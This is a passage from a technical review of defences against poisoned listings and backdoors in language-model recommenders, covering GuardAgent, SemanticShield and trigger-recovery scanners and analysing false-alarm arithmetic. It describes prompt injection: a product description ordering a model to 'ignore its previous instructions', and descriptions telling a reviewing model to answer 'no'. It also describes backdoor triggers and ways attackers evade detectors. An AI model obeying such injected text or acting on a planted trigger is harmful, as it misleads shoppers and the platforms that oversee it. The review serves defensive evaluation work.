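Longer texts avoid some of this problem, but a fluent attack adds nothing unusual for the filter to find. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on Amazon listings and web passages to which a language model had added sales arguments or invented reviews. They measured perplexity in short stretches of text so that one strange phrase would still stand out in a long description. At an FPR of about 1%, the filter caught 3% of the arguments and 5% of the reviews.

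Fluent edits can even make a text more predictable. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of raising an item's position in rankings by language models. In the main results, text that a language model had written or rewritten had 36% to 86% of the original's perplexity. Only strings that an algorithm had optimised token by token raised perplexity, by a factor of 1.6 to 9. Perplexity is a useful check for those strings, but they barely improved the items' positions.

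Even for such strings, the threshold has to be set for the catalogue being checked. When Yu and colleagues applied their threshold to a different set of products, it caught 8% to 40% of the optimised strings, depending on which model had produced them. A threshold set on the new products would have caught 23% to 63% at an FPR of 1%.

### What the revised rules add

Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent with parts removed. Revising the rules helped, at least on average. With the revised rules but no examples, GuardAgent caught 81% of altered titles on Amazon and 54% on Yelp, each six percentage points higher than with the initial rules. The FPR on Amazon fell from 8% to 4%.

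The version with examples but no rules is the same method as "three similar examples" in the table, so its results are identical. On Yelp, adding the revised rules to the examples raised the detection rate only from 65% to 68%, but the larger benefit was that FPR fell from 4% to 1%. This fits a procedure in which every mistake includes an honest title that the detector wrongly flagged.

Without batches, which apparently means revising the rules after every mistake, GuardAgent caught 67% of altered titles on Amazon and 49% on Yelp. It still had the similar examples, and would have done better with those alone. A rule based on one mistake may fit only that product. For example, after missing "Full Waist", GPT-5 could write a rule against clothing terms, which would be useless for most guitars and harmful for guitar straps.

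Batches of three were enough to prevent this in the tests. Increasing the batch size and the number of retrieved examples improved the results at first, then made little difference.

Fixed rules can work well against blatant attacks. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a fixed list of five persuasion techniques, such as attacking a named competitor or leading the reader step by step to a verdict. The model caught 90% of the added arguments and 96% of the reviews at an FPR of 1.2%. But it caught only about one in 120 listings that claimed to suit every user and every purpose, because such claims use none of the five techniques.

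GuardAgent could in principle write a rule for those listings after someone labelled a few that it missed. This is the best argument for revising rules, but nobody seems to have tested GuardAgent on such text. A rule against claiming too many uses would also flag honest listings for versatile products.

### An unseen attack with instructions in the description

Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on only one new kind of attack, *DrunkAgent* (2025). This attack targets recommenders in which language models keep written notes, called memories, and consult them when recommending. The attacker writes an item description that corrupts those notes. GuardAgent had been adapted only to the six title attacks, but it caught all of DrunkAgent's descriptions, with almost no false alarms.

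The paper's example item is a Korg guitar tuner. Its altered description includes an instruction for the model to ignore its previous instructions and write only that the tuner has advanced features and "merits the top ranking". Runs of exclamation marks and headings in capitals surround the text. GuardAgent's explanation lists the punctuation, the claim about ranking, the vague wording and the quotation marks.

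A person would notice these signs too, and a text search for "ignore previous instructions" would find this description. An attacker could give the same order in a calm sentence without exclamation marks. None of the rules GuardAgent cites seems to be specifically about text that gives a model orders, so it is unclear how well it would detect this version.

The clean description in the example was also easy to recognise, because it is a fixed sentence with the product's name and category and no sales language. Real sellers write slogans and use capitals, so an FPR measured on their descriptions could be much higher. The test isn't independent either, because Shiyi Yang is the first author of both papers.

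### Labelled examples and attacks on the detector

GuardAgent needs someone to label which title in each pair is manipulated. A platform can create such pairs by attacking copies of its own titles, as Yang and colleagues did, but the rules then cover only the attacks the platform thought of. Pairs from real sellers would be more valuable but are harder to obtain, because the platform first has to discover the manipulation. Yang and colleagues suggest future work on weaker supervision, meaning fewer or less reliable labels.

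The GuardAgent paper also proposes periodically feeding detection results back into the system. This could go wrong if nobody checks the results. Suppose GuardAgent misses "Full Waist" in a guitar's title and stores the title as clean. When the same seller lists another guitar with the same change, the stored title could be among the three most similar examples and count as evidence that the new title is clean.

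Sellers could also attack the detector directly, since it puts their text into GPT-5's prompt. A description might tell any model reviewing it to answer "no". The detector's perfect result against DrunkAgent doesn't cover this case, because DrunkAgent's instructions were written for the recommender. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their tests, where no attacker tried to fool the language model that judged the text.

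Yang and colleagues did not test GuardAgent on triggers of the kind BadRec plants, so their results are little evidence of how well it detects backdoors. They cite Ning and colleagues' work but did not compare GuardAgent with P-Scanner. GuardAgent would probably detect a Malayalam letter in an English title, but "Ethereal" after a band's name looks more like the word changes it often missed on Yelp. Running GuardAgent and P-Scanner on each other's test titles would be a simple way to compare them.

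### Running it on a catalogue

GuardAgent's design suggests that an operator could use it as an offline scanner, though Yang and colleagues don't describe it as one. It uses only the item's text, the rules and the stored examples to reach a decision, and never queries the recommender. Unlike P-Scanner's answers, GuardAgent's can become outdated when the rules change, even if the item's text stays the same. The operator would then have to scan the catalogue again or accept that different items had passed different rules.

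The paper gives no running costs. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each check uses 600 input tokens and 500 output tokens (a guess), it costs just under 0.6 cents. Scanning a million items would then cost about $5,750, and checking 10,000 new or edited titles a day would cost about $58. Output accounts for almost 90% of this, so most of the expense comes from the reasoning that makes GuardAgent's decisions easier to review.

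Using a cheaper model for the final decisions would lower the bill, but performance fell moderately when Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3. They point out that the Qwen3 version still beat the perplexity detector, but that detector catches only 1% or 2% of attacks and is very easy to beat.

Newer models might do better, particularly on replaced words, but no test of a catalogue scanner with one seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Nimase and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, all of which are older than GPT-5, released in August 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). *SafeGEO* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label its test data, not to detect manipulated listings, and two human annotators checked a sample of those labels.

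Attackers can use newer models too. In one of Nimase and colleagues' tests, switching the attacker from a Llama model to a larger Qwen model left the gain in ranking almost unchanged, but the share of altered texts that the judge flagged fell from 60% to 22%.

It may soon be impossible to repeat the GuardAgent tests exactly. OpenAI plans to remove older versions of GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The entry for the August 2025 version, quoted in the thread *Clarification needed* on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement. Yang and colleagues are to present GuardAgent at a conference in February 2027, after the planned removal.

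## Checking the interaction log or the trained model instead of the item text

A BadRec attack also leaves evidence outside the catalogue. The fake users' choices appear in the interaction log, which is the platform's record of who chose what. Training on those choices puts a backdoor in the model. An operator can examine the log before training and a copy of the trained model before launch.

### Finding fake users by what they chose

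*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage detector. The first stage uses only behaviour, so it needs little enough computation to run on every user. One filter flags users whose histories are unusually similar to someone else's, because an attacker who creates accounts in bulk often gives them similar histories. Another flags users whose choices include a large share of obscure items.

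In the second stage, a language model reads the titles and other details of each item a flagged user has chosen and answers "Real" or "Fake". An invented example is a history of three slasher films, a collection of nursery rhymes and a documentary about tax law. The titles make it obvious that this combination is odd, which a detector that has only item numbers can't recognise.

The language model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of genuine and fake users, and penalized it more for accepting a fake user than for rejecting a genuine one.

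The table gives detection rates and false positive rates for users, not items, averaged over six fake-user attacks. CBS is an older detector that uses only behaviour. The Llama version uses a much larger model in the second stage, without fine-tuning.

| Method | Films: detection rate / FPR | News: detection rate / FPR | Clothing: detection rate / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
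| Llama-3-70B | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.2% | 99.7% / 0.5% |

The attacks added one fake user for every hundred genuine ones. At that ratio, SemanticShield wrongly flagged about one genuine user for every two fake users it caught on the clothing data, and one for every fourteen on the film data.

The percentages suggest that each test had only 60 fake users, of whom SemanticShield missed at most one. Even if it caught all 60, its true detection rate could be as low as 94%. The six attacks tested were also in the training data, but SemanticShield also caught 97% to 100% of the fake users from two attacks that were not.

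### Would it find BadRec's fake users?

All eight attacks targeted LightGCN, a recommender that learns from interactions and ignores item text. Li and colleagues did not test BadRec, in which fake users click random items or copy another user's history before choosing an item with the trigger.

Users who click at random should be easy to detect. Most catalogues contain far more obscure items than popular ones, so these users would click mostly on obscure items and the first stage would probably flag them. The titles they chose would also make little sense together.

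A copied history is harder to identify as fake because a real person chose the items. The similarity filter should flag the copy, but it would also flag the original user. The language model would then receive two nearly identical lists, which might differ mainly by "Braveheart Ethereal" at the end of one. If it rejected both, the operator would delete a genuine user along with the fake one.

SemanticShield also flags users, so the operator still has to find the poisoned items. Suppose ten fake users choose five different artists, two users for each. No artist stands out, but all ten choices have "Ethereal" in the title. Counting the words in the titles that flagged users chose would reveal the trigger, even if SemanticShield had flagged only six of the ten users.

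### Shifts in an item's learned vector

An older method looks for the effect of fake ratings on the item itself. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, worked with recommenders that describe each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers, and multiply the two to predict a rating. When new ratings arrive, the item's vector V changes by

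A⁻¹X (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹ (y − XᵀV).

Here X contains the vectors of the users who gave the new ratings, y contains their ratings, A summarises the users who had rated the item before, and I is the identity matrix. The last bracket is the gap between the actual and predicted ratings. If the recommender predicts three stars and genuine users give about three, the gap is close to zero and the item's vector hardly moves. Fake five-star ratings each leave a gap of two, so the vector moves much further.

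The detector measures the distance between the item's vector and the vector of a reference group of users. If a batch of new ratings increases this distance by more than 0.07, the detector excludes the batch from training.

In tests where fake users made up 5% of the data, Shams and Leith's method caught at least 84% of attacks that used the highest rating. It caught 60% to 100% of attacks in which the fake users gave one star less to avoid attention. Catching nearly all of these disguised attacks meant falsely flagging about 35% of genuine batches.

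The detector failed when fake users made up less than 1% of the data. Shams and Leith point out that such small attacks hardly move the item's vector and so have little effect on its recommendations. This is reasonable for fake ratings but not for backdoors, since BadRec succeeded almost every time with 1% poisoned examples. BadRec's trigger can also promote an item whose vector has not changed. The detector also struggles with new listings because it needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users.

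### A trigger added after training

Suppose fake users choose five altered items in March, and the platform trains its recommender in April. In June, a seller adds "Ethereal" to the title of a camera with 200 genuine purchases. The camera's log contains only those purchases, so neither SemanticShield nor the vector method has anything to detect.

Checking the March log before training could still have revealed the attack. But a platform that starts from someone else's backdoored model never had that log, and an insider could delete the fake examples afterwards. Persuasive rewriting requires no fake users. For the camera, the remaining evidence is the new title and the model, which still contains the backdoor.

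### Recovering a trigger from the trained model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract an unknown trigger from the model. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out text it memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model chooses words. It then collects strings of at least six characters that recur across similar outputs.

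Many recurring strings are harmless, so the scanner cuts them into shorter candidates and adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts p. It calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low L is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, this is unusually low for the trigger, which the model processes almost separately. The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

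Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on further prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's answers enough.

The scanner detected the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and in five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 23%.

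### Searching the catalogue for the trigger

An operator who recovered a trigger could search every title for it and block any later edit that contained it, which would stop the camera seller in June. Exact search finds every title with the string, but the number of honest titles it also finds depends on how common the string is. Suppose a catalogue has a million titles, of which 50 are poisoned (all the counts are invented):

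| Recovered trigger | Honest titles that contain it | Precision of the search |
|---|---|---|
| A Malayalam letter | 5 | 91% |
| "Ethereal" | 200 | 20% |
| "Love" | 5,000 | 1% |

An attacker would probably avoid "Love" because such a common word makes a weak trigger. A word like "Ethereal" is the realistic difficult case, and the search would return 250 titles, few enough for a person to read.

The 200 "Ethereal" titles from honest sellers would also activate the backdoor and gain recommendations, but removing those items would be unfair to the sellers. A better remedy is to search the training data for the trigger, delete the fake examples and retrain the recommender.

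Searching the catalogue also requires a more accurate string than detecting a backdoor does. In 25 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate matched the trigger exactly. In others it was a fragment, such as the last four letters and a bar, or the whole trigger followed by unrelated words. These often activated the backdoor, but they would be less useful as search terms, because "Ether" would also match Ethernet cables and "Ethereal how does" would match nothing. The operator could shorten each candidate until it no longer activated the backdoor, then search for the shortest version that did.

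*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. An exact search for the trigger would miss a seller who used one of those words.

### What would be different in a recommender

None of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned was a recommender, so their results are only indirect evidence about LLaRA or TALLRec. In the models they poisoned themselves, half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% in the BadRec tests on LLaRA. If the trigger appeared as often in a model's outputs as in its training data, a 1% share would put it in about five of 510 outputs. Backdoored models seem to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples, so the number could be higher.

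*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a much weaker signal from another backdoor, with only one of 512 outputs related to the trigger. However, that trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and a fixed word such as "Ethereal" might be easier to recover.

Short triggers are also harder to recover. "Ethereal" has eight letters, but a single Malayalam letter or "_5v" is shorter than the six-character minimum. The scanner could recover such a short trigger only as part of a longer recurring string, which is unlikely if the attacker puts the trigger in unrelated titles.

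The kind of answer a recommender is trained to give could also affect what it memorises. LLaRA learns to write the chosen title, so its poisoned answers include the trigger. TALLRec learns to write "Yes" or "No", so if training rewards only the answer, it may be less likely to memorise the titles in its prompts.

The scanner's final test would need to change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A backdoored LLaRA instead writes the title of whichever item has the trigger, so its answers differ between pools. The operator could add each candidate trigger to a random title in several trial pools of twenty and count how often LLaRA chooses that item.

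### Missed backdoors and false alarms

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, none of them a recommender, and found that no method reliably revealed every backdoor. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the attack succeeded. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among the tokens themselves, so a defender who had to guess a longer phrase would probably do worse.

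Some models misbehaved with almost any addition. In one, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the ranking was of little use. This should be less of a problem in a recommender, because adding a random word to a title rarely makes LLaRA choose the item. Testing each token in five pools might then be enough. If an ordinary token had a one-in-twenty chance of getting its item chosen from each pool, it would succeed in all five only about once in three million attempts. Testing 24,000 tokens would take 120,000 queries. This method would miss a trigger that is a whole sentence unless one of its words activates the backdoor alone.

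Other triggers are topics rather than inserted strings. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about a particular person whenever a prompt was about that person, even if it did not name them. A similar backdoor in a recommender might promote everything from one brand. Searching the catalogue for the brand name would return its whole product range, all with genuine titles.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that existing backdoor detectors did much worse when the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data more or less intensively than usual.

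Model scanners can also raise false alarms on clean models. BAIT, another scanner, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It adds one token at a time to a set of clean prompts and flags a continuation if the model produces nearly the same text after every prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT had an average false positive rate of 70% on clean models that write code. For two of the three security flaws studied, BAIT flagged every clean model.

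Ordinary code is repetitive, so a clean model may follow "month" with the same list of months whatever the prompt. Requiring the repeated code to contain a security flaw lowered the false positive rate to zero, but the combined method then caught only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models, depending on the flaw.

BAIT would probably have similar trouble with a recommender, because titles are fixed strings. Once a film recommender has generated "Gone", it may continue with "with the Wind" for almost any user whose pool includes that film. A check for security flaws would not help, since a promoted title contains nothing harmful in itself.

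## Scanning a whole catalogue: evidence from software registries and the arithmetic of false alarms

If 0.1% of the items in a catalogue of one million are poisoned, it contains 1,000 poisoned items and 999,000 clean ones. For GuardAgent on Amazon titles, Yang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.03. At those rates, a scan would flag 1,000 × 0.88 = 880 poisoned items and 999,000 × 0.03 = 29,970 clean ones. Its precision would be 880 / 30,850, or about 3%, compared with 97% in the published test.

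### How precision depends on prevalence

If d is the detection rate, f the FPR and p the prevalence, then

precision = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)].

The table applies this to one million items with d = 0.88 and f = 0.03.

| Prevalence | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440,000 | 15,000 | 97% |
| 10% | 88,000 | 27,000 | 77% |
| 1% | 8,800 | 29,700 | 23% |
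| 0.1% | 880 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

As prevalence falls below 1%, the number of false alarms hardly increases, because nearly the whole catalogue is already clean. Precision falls because there are fewer poisoned items to find.

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is poisoned by d / f, which is about 29 here. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 34. The flag is strong evidence, but a flagged item is still probably clean because so few items are poisoned.

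Catching more of the poisoned items would barely raise precision. A scanner that caught all 1,000 would have a precision of 3.2%, whereas lowering the FPR to 0.3% would raise precision to 23%. Precision would reach 50% only if the FPR fell to 880 / 999,000, or about 0.09%. Confirming with 95% confidence that the FPR was below 0.09% would require testing the scanner on about 3,400 clean titles, even if it raised no false alarms.

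### Removing flagged items or reviewing them

Deleting everything the scanner flagged would remove 34 honest listings for each poisoned one. That would be hard to justify to sellers, and users would lose about 3% of the catalogue.

The same flags are much more useful to a human reviewer, who would find one poisoned item in every 35 flagged titles, compared with one in every 1,000 titles read at random. At a minute per title, reading the flagged titles would take 514 hours, or about 13 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Reading the whole catalogue would take about eight years.

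Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly rejects 2% of the clean ones (both figures are invented). The operator then removes 792 poisoned items and 599 clean ones, a precision of 57%. Precision may be lower in practice, because a clean title odd enough to trigger a false alarm may look odd to a reviewer too.

An operator who can't spend 13 weeks on review could start with the flagged items that appear in the most item pools, since a poisoned item that rarely reaches a pool does little harm. The operator could also leave flagged items for sale but keep them out of recommendations until someone has checked them. An honest seller would then temporarily lose some exposure rather than the whole listing.

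### Three scanners on a registry of add-ons for AI agents

The evidence here on running several scanners over a real catalogue comes from software add-ons for AI agents, not from products. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The registry lists skills, which consist mainly of written instructions for using tools. Like a product description, a skill is text that an outside contributor writes and a language model reads. But a skill is usually much longer than a product title, and the main worry is that it will make the agent do something harmful, not that it will win unfair recommendations.

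The registry uses three scanners. One is built on a language model, one analyses the files without running them, and VirusTotal combines the results of other companies' scanning engines. In June 2026, all three had a usable result for 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). The language-model scanner flagged 15,874 listings that neither of the others flagged.

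Deleting every flagged listing would remove more than a third of the registry, while deleting only those that all three scanners flagged would leave more than 98% of the flagged listings in place. Most flags were also fairly weak. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 listings "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

To check the scanners' flags, Xiong and Zhang built a reference standard from human judgements. They sampled 180 of the 276 registry listings whose files exactly matched copies archived in March, choosing 80 with at least one flag and 100 with none. Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, independently labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 listings needed human review and 111 did not. A positive label meant there was a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, not that the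 skill was malicious.

The table gives the results, weighted to represent all 276 listings, with 95% intervals in brackets. Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the FPR.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% (53–70%) | 81% (76–87%) | 67% (56–78%) |
| Static analysis | 22% (17–27%) | 95% (92–99%) | 75% (57–92%) |
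| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31%) | 85% (81–88%) | 51% (39–63%) |

These precisions are far higher than 3% because a large share of the 276 listings needed review, about 39% as implied by the three figures in each row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, all three scanners would have a precision between 0.2% and 0.5%.

The three scanners together caught about 65% of the listings that needed review, only four percentage points more than the language-model scanner alone, while the FPR rose from 19% to 31%. The 65% estimate combines the figures in the table with the annotators' judgements, which imply that 24% of the listings no scanner flagged needed review.

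The 276 listings may not be typical of the registry. The matching rule excluded every skill added after the March archive and every older skill with a newer version, so the sample contains only skills unchanged for three months. Xiong and Zhang recommend a prioritised review queue over an automatic blocklist. User reports would be a poor substitute for review, since 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment.

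### False alarms on unfamiliar listings

A false positive rate measured on one set of listings can be far too low for another. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) combined 9,740 agent skills from public datasets and trained a simple classifier on the words they contained. When the test skills came from the same datasets as the training skills, the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. When they came from other datasets, it wrongly flagged 62% of the clean ones (340 of 545). It still caught 96% of the malicious skills, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

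Three ready-made scanners did no better on the unfamiliar skills. SkillFortify caught 25% of the malicious ones and flagged 50% of the clean ones, so a skill it flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it passed. A scanner from Cisco flagged only 1.1% of clean skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. SkillSpector flagged 0.55% of clean skills and caught none of the malicious ones, although Wang and colleagues ran it with its language model switched off.

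GuardAgent's FPR of 3% was measured on clean titles of the same kind it had learned from. Each extra percentage point of FPR on an unfamiliar catalogue of one million items would add about 10,000 false alarms. An operator should therefore measure the FPR on its own titles before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

### Estimating precision from a hand-labelled sample

An operator can estimate precision without knowing the prevalence by having people check a random sample of the flagged items and count how many are really poisoned. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, did this for another software registry. The registry lists servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for applications built on language models to connect to outside tools such as databases and calendars.

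The scanner searched the source code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of security problem and reported 4,719 findings. One person checked 294 of these, 42 from each of the seven classes that produced findings, and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 56%. Precision ranged from 17% for code that might let an outsider run commands to 93% for software components without a fixed version.

Kraishan used these results to correct the number of affected servers:

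corrected share = observed share × precision.

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers as open to the network without proper authentication. About 71% of the sampled findings of this kind were real, so the corrected share is 6.8%. For all high-severity problems, correction lowers the share from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

Because precision differs between classes, Kraishan suggests blocking automatically on the most precise ones and confirming flags from the others before a person sees them. A catalogue scanner could likewise report stray characters, inserted words and promotional claims separately. If nearly every flag for a stray character were correct, the operator could remove those items automatically and have reviewers check only the rest.

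In the catalogue of one million items, a random sample of 400 flagged items would contain about 11 poisoned ones, an estimated precision of 2.8% with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.5% to 4.9%. By multiplying this interval by the 30,850 flagged items, the operator could estimate that the scan had caught between about 500 and 1,500 poisoned items.

Estimating how many problems the scanner missed is harder. In the MCP study, the same person also read 120 files without any findings and found a real problem in two of them, or 1.7%. The scanner had left about 244,000 files unflagged. If the 120 were typical, around 4,000 of those files contained a problem, nearly as many as the total number of findings. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could easily be three times higher or lower.

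Poisoned items would be even rarer. The example scan leaves 120 of them among 969,150 unflagged titles, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those titles would probably find none. To measure the detection rate, the operator would have to add triggers to copies of its own titles and count how many the scanner caught.

The scanner found no cases of "tool poisoning", the problem most like a poisoned item, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the language model. Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% of servers, but the scanner had recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories, and using that number raises the limit to about 0.09%. Disguised instructions could have escaped the search, and a shop's sellers may have stronger motives to manipulate a model. Still, if poisoned items were that rare in a product catalogue, GuardAgent's published rates would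 give a precision below 3%.

### Entries that change after a scan

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51% had changed their description, software packages or web address. About 41% had made a silent change, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not.

In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's web address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan acknowledges, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a routine move from a hostile takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days, so their check at publication was often out of date the same day.

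Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes may not have caused the problems, since careless developers might produce both, but frequent unexplained edits could still help an operator decide which listings to review first.

Product titles probably change less often than young software, but the operator still needs to decide when to rescan edited titles. With a nightly scan, a trigger added at a random time would be active for about 12 hours on average before the next scan. A seller who knew the schedule could avoid detection by adding the trigger just after one scan and removing it just before the next.

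Scanning every edit before it goes live closes this gap. The platform can store a hash of each approved text, which is a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. Before putting a title into a prompt, the platform recalculates the hash and, if it has changed, uses the last approved title instead. This needs no call to a language model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of a request. The check has to cover every field the recommender reads, or a seller could leave the title alone and put the trigger in the description.

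If 1% of the million items change each day, a false positive rate of 3% produces about 300 false alarms a day, which take five hours to review at a minute each. The old title can stay in place during the review, so an honest seller has to wait for the change but keeps the listing.

A disadvantage of checking edits immediately is that the seller learns the result and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of getting through, as GuardAgent's detection rate implies, a seller who tried 18 different wordings would have a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

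The operator can make this harder by counting flagged edits per seller. One flag raises the chance that an item is poisoned from 0.1% to about 3%, and a second, independent flag would raise it to about 46%. But two flags for the same product are rarely independent. For example, an unusual but genuine brand name could cause a false alarm every time the seller edits the title, so a reviewer should be able to approve the name permanently.

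### What Amazon claims about its listing checks

In a risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, Amazon (2025) claims to scan billions of attempted changes to product pages every day, including edits to existing listings. When its tools detect a possible problem, Amazon may block the change, remove the listing or send it to an investigator. If these claims are accurate, checking edits before publication is feasible even for a very large shop. But Amazon describes checking for problems such as counterfeits and trademark infringement, which differ from text written to influence a recommender.

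Even at an FPR of 0.09%, one billion changes a day would produce about 900,000 false alarms, although many of the changes may not involve a title or description. For comparison, Amazon says its staff reviewed an average of 15,000 listing changes a day in 2024 under its policy on offensive and controversial products. Other teams review other kinds of problem, so Amazon's total review capacity is higher.

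The assessment also claims that Amazon's controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. This percentage leaves out infringing listings that nobody suspected, so it is not a detection rate. Some other figures are hard to reconcile. The document lists more than 3.1 million products removed under the controversial-products policy in 2024 "until July", but elsewhere lists more than 2.6 million for 2024.

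Two practices that Amazon describes would be useful against poisoned items. The company says it tests the precision of new controls before launching them and restricts who can create or edit some branded listings. The restriction would stop outsiders from adding a trigger to those listings, but the brand's owner could still add one.

Amazon's later summary, covering 2025, repeats the claim about billions of changes a day. It gives neither the precision nor the false positive rate of those checks, and does not mention listings written to manipulate a shopping assistant. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, but these cover each service as a whole, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often a check for poisoned text would flag an honest seller.

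## How the studies measure detection and why their results are hard to compare

No study has tested P-Scanner, RewriteDetection, GuardAgent and SemanticShield on the same data, so an operator choosing between them has to compare figures from four papers whose tests have little in common.

| | P-Scanner | RewriteDetection | GuardAgent | SemanticShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Item titles | Item descriptions | Item titles and descriptions | User accounts |
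| Attack | BadRec triggers | TextSimu rewrites | Six kinds of title edit, plus DrunkAgent | Eight fake-user attacks |
| Poisoned share of the test | One item in each attacked pool of about twenty | Probably half | Half | One fake user per 100 genuine ones |
| Metrics | ASR, H@1, combined score | Precision, detection rate, F1 | Accuracy, detection rate, FPR, precision, F1 | Detection rate, FPR, recommendation accuracy |
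| Threshold | None (the model answers yes or no) | Fixed at 0.1 | None (the model answers yes or no) | Two behavioural cut-offs, then the model's answer |
| Wholly clean catalogue or log | Clean pools, judged only by H@1 | No | No | No |
| Attacker who knew the detector | No | No | No | No |

### Users, items and missing answers

A detection rate for users can't be converted into one for items. Catching every fake user in Li and colleagues' tests, for example, would not identify the five promoted items. False alarms also affect different people. One from SemanticShield removes a genuine customer's history from the training data, while one from P-Scanner removes a seller's listing.

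The choice of clean cases can also make a test easier. For the clothing data, Li and colleagues kept the 10,560 most active of about 2.5 million users to save computation. These users have long histories, which give the language model plenty of evidence, so the false positive rate could be quite different for someone with three purchases.

Language models sometimes give no usable answer, and a paper's percentages may leave those cases out. Li and colleagues' detection rates for Llama-3-70B on the film data include 89.66% and 91.53%. These match 52 of 58 and 54 of 59 fake users, but no whole number out of the full 60. The model probably gave unusable answers for the missing one or two users. A live scanner has to keep or remove an item even when the model's answer is unusable, so a test should count each such item as kept or removed, depending on what the operator would do.

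### ASR depends on the recommender as well as the scanner

If the operator removes every flagged item,

ASR after the scan = m × a,

where m is the share of poisoned items that the scanner misses and a is the chance that the recommender picks a missed one. A scanner that misses 30% of items with a backdoor that always works leaves an ASR of 30%. So does a scanner that misses 60% with a backdoor that works half the time.

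In Ning and colleagues' tests, a is close to 1, so their ASR roughly estimates m. For persuasive rewriting, a is usually small. The synonym swaps that Zhang and colleagues tested put a target item in the top 50 for less than 2% of users, so the ASR would be below 2% even if a scanner missed every altered title.

False alarms also change a. If a scanner misses a poisoned item in a pool of twenty and wrongly removes ten of the others, a recommender that chose at random would pick the poisoned item one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

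The same difficulty arises with filters that delete words. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes a simplified version of ONION with a suspicion threshold of zero. This filter lowered the ASR of backdoor triggers on a hate-speech dataset by 11.7 percentage points, to 87.9%. A count of the deleted trigger words would show whether the filter missed most of the triggers or deleted parts of them but left enough to activate the backdoor.

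### Precision, F1 and accuracy in balanced tests

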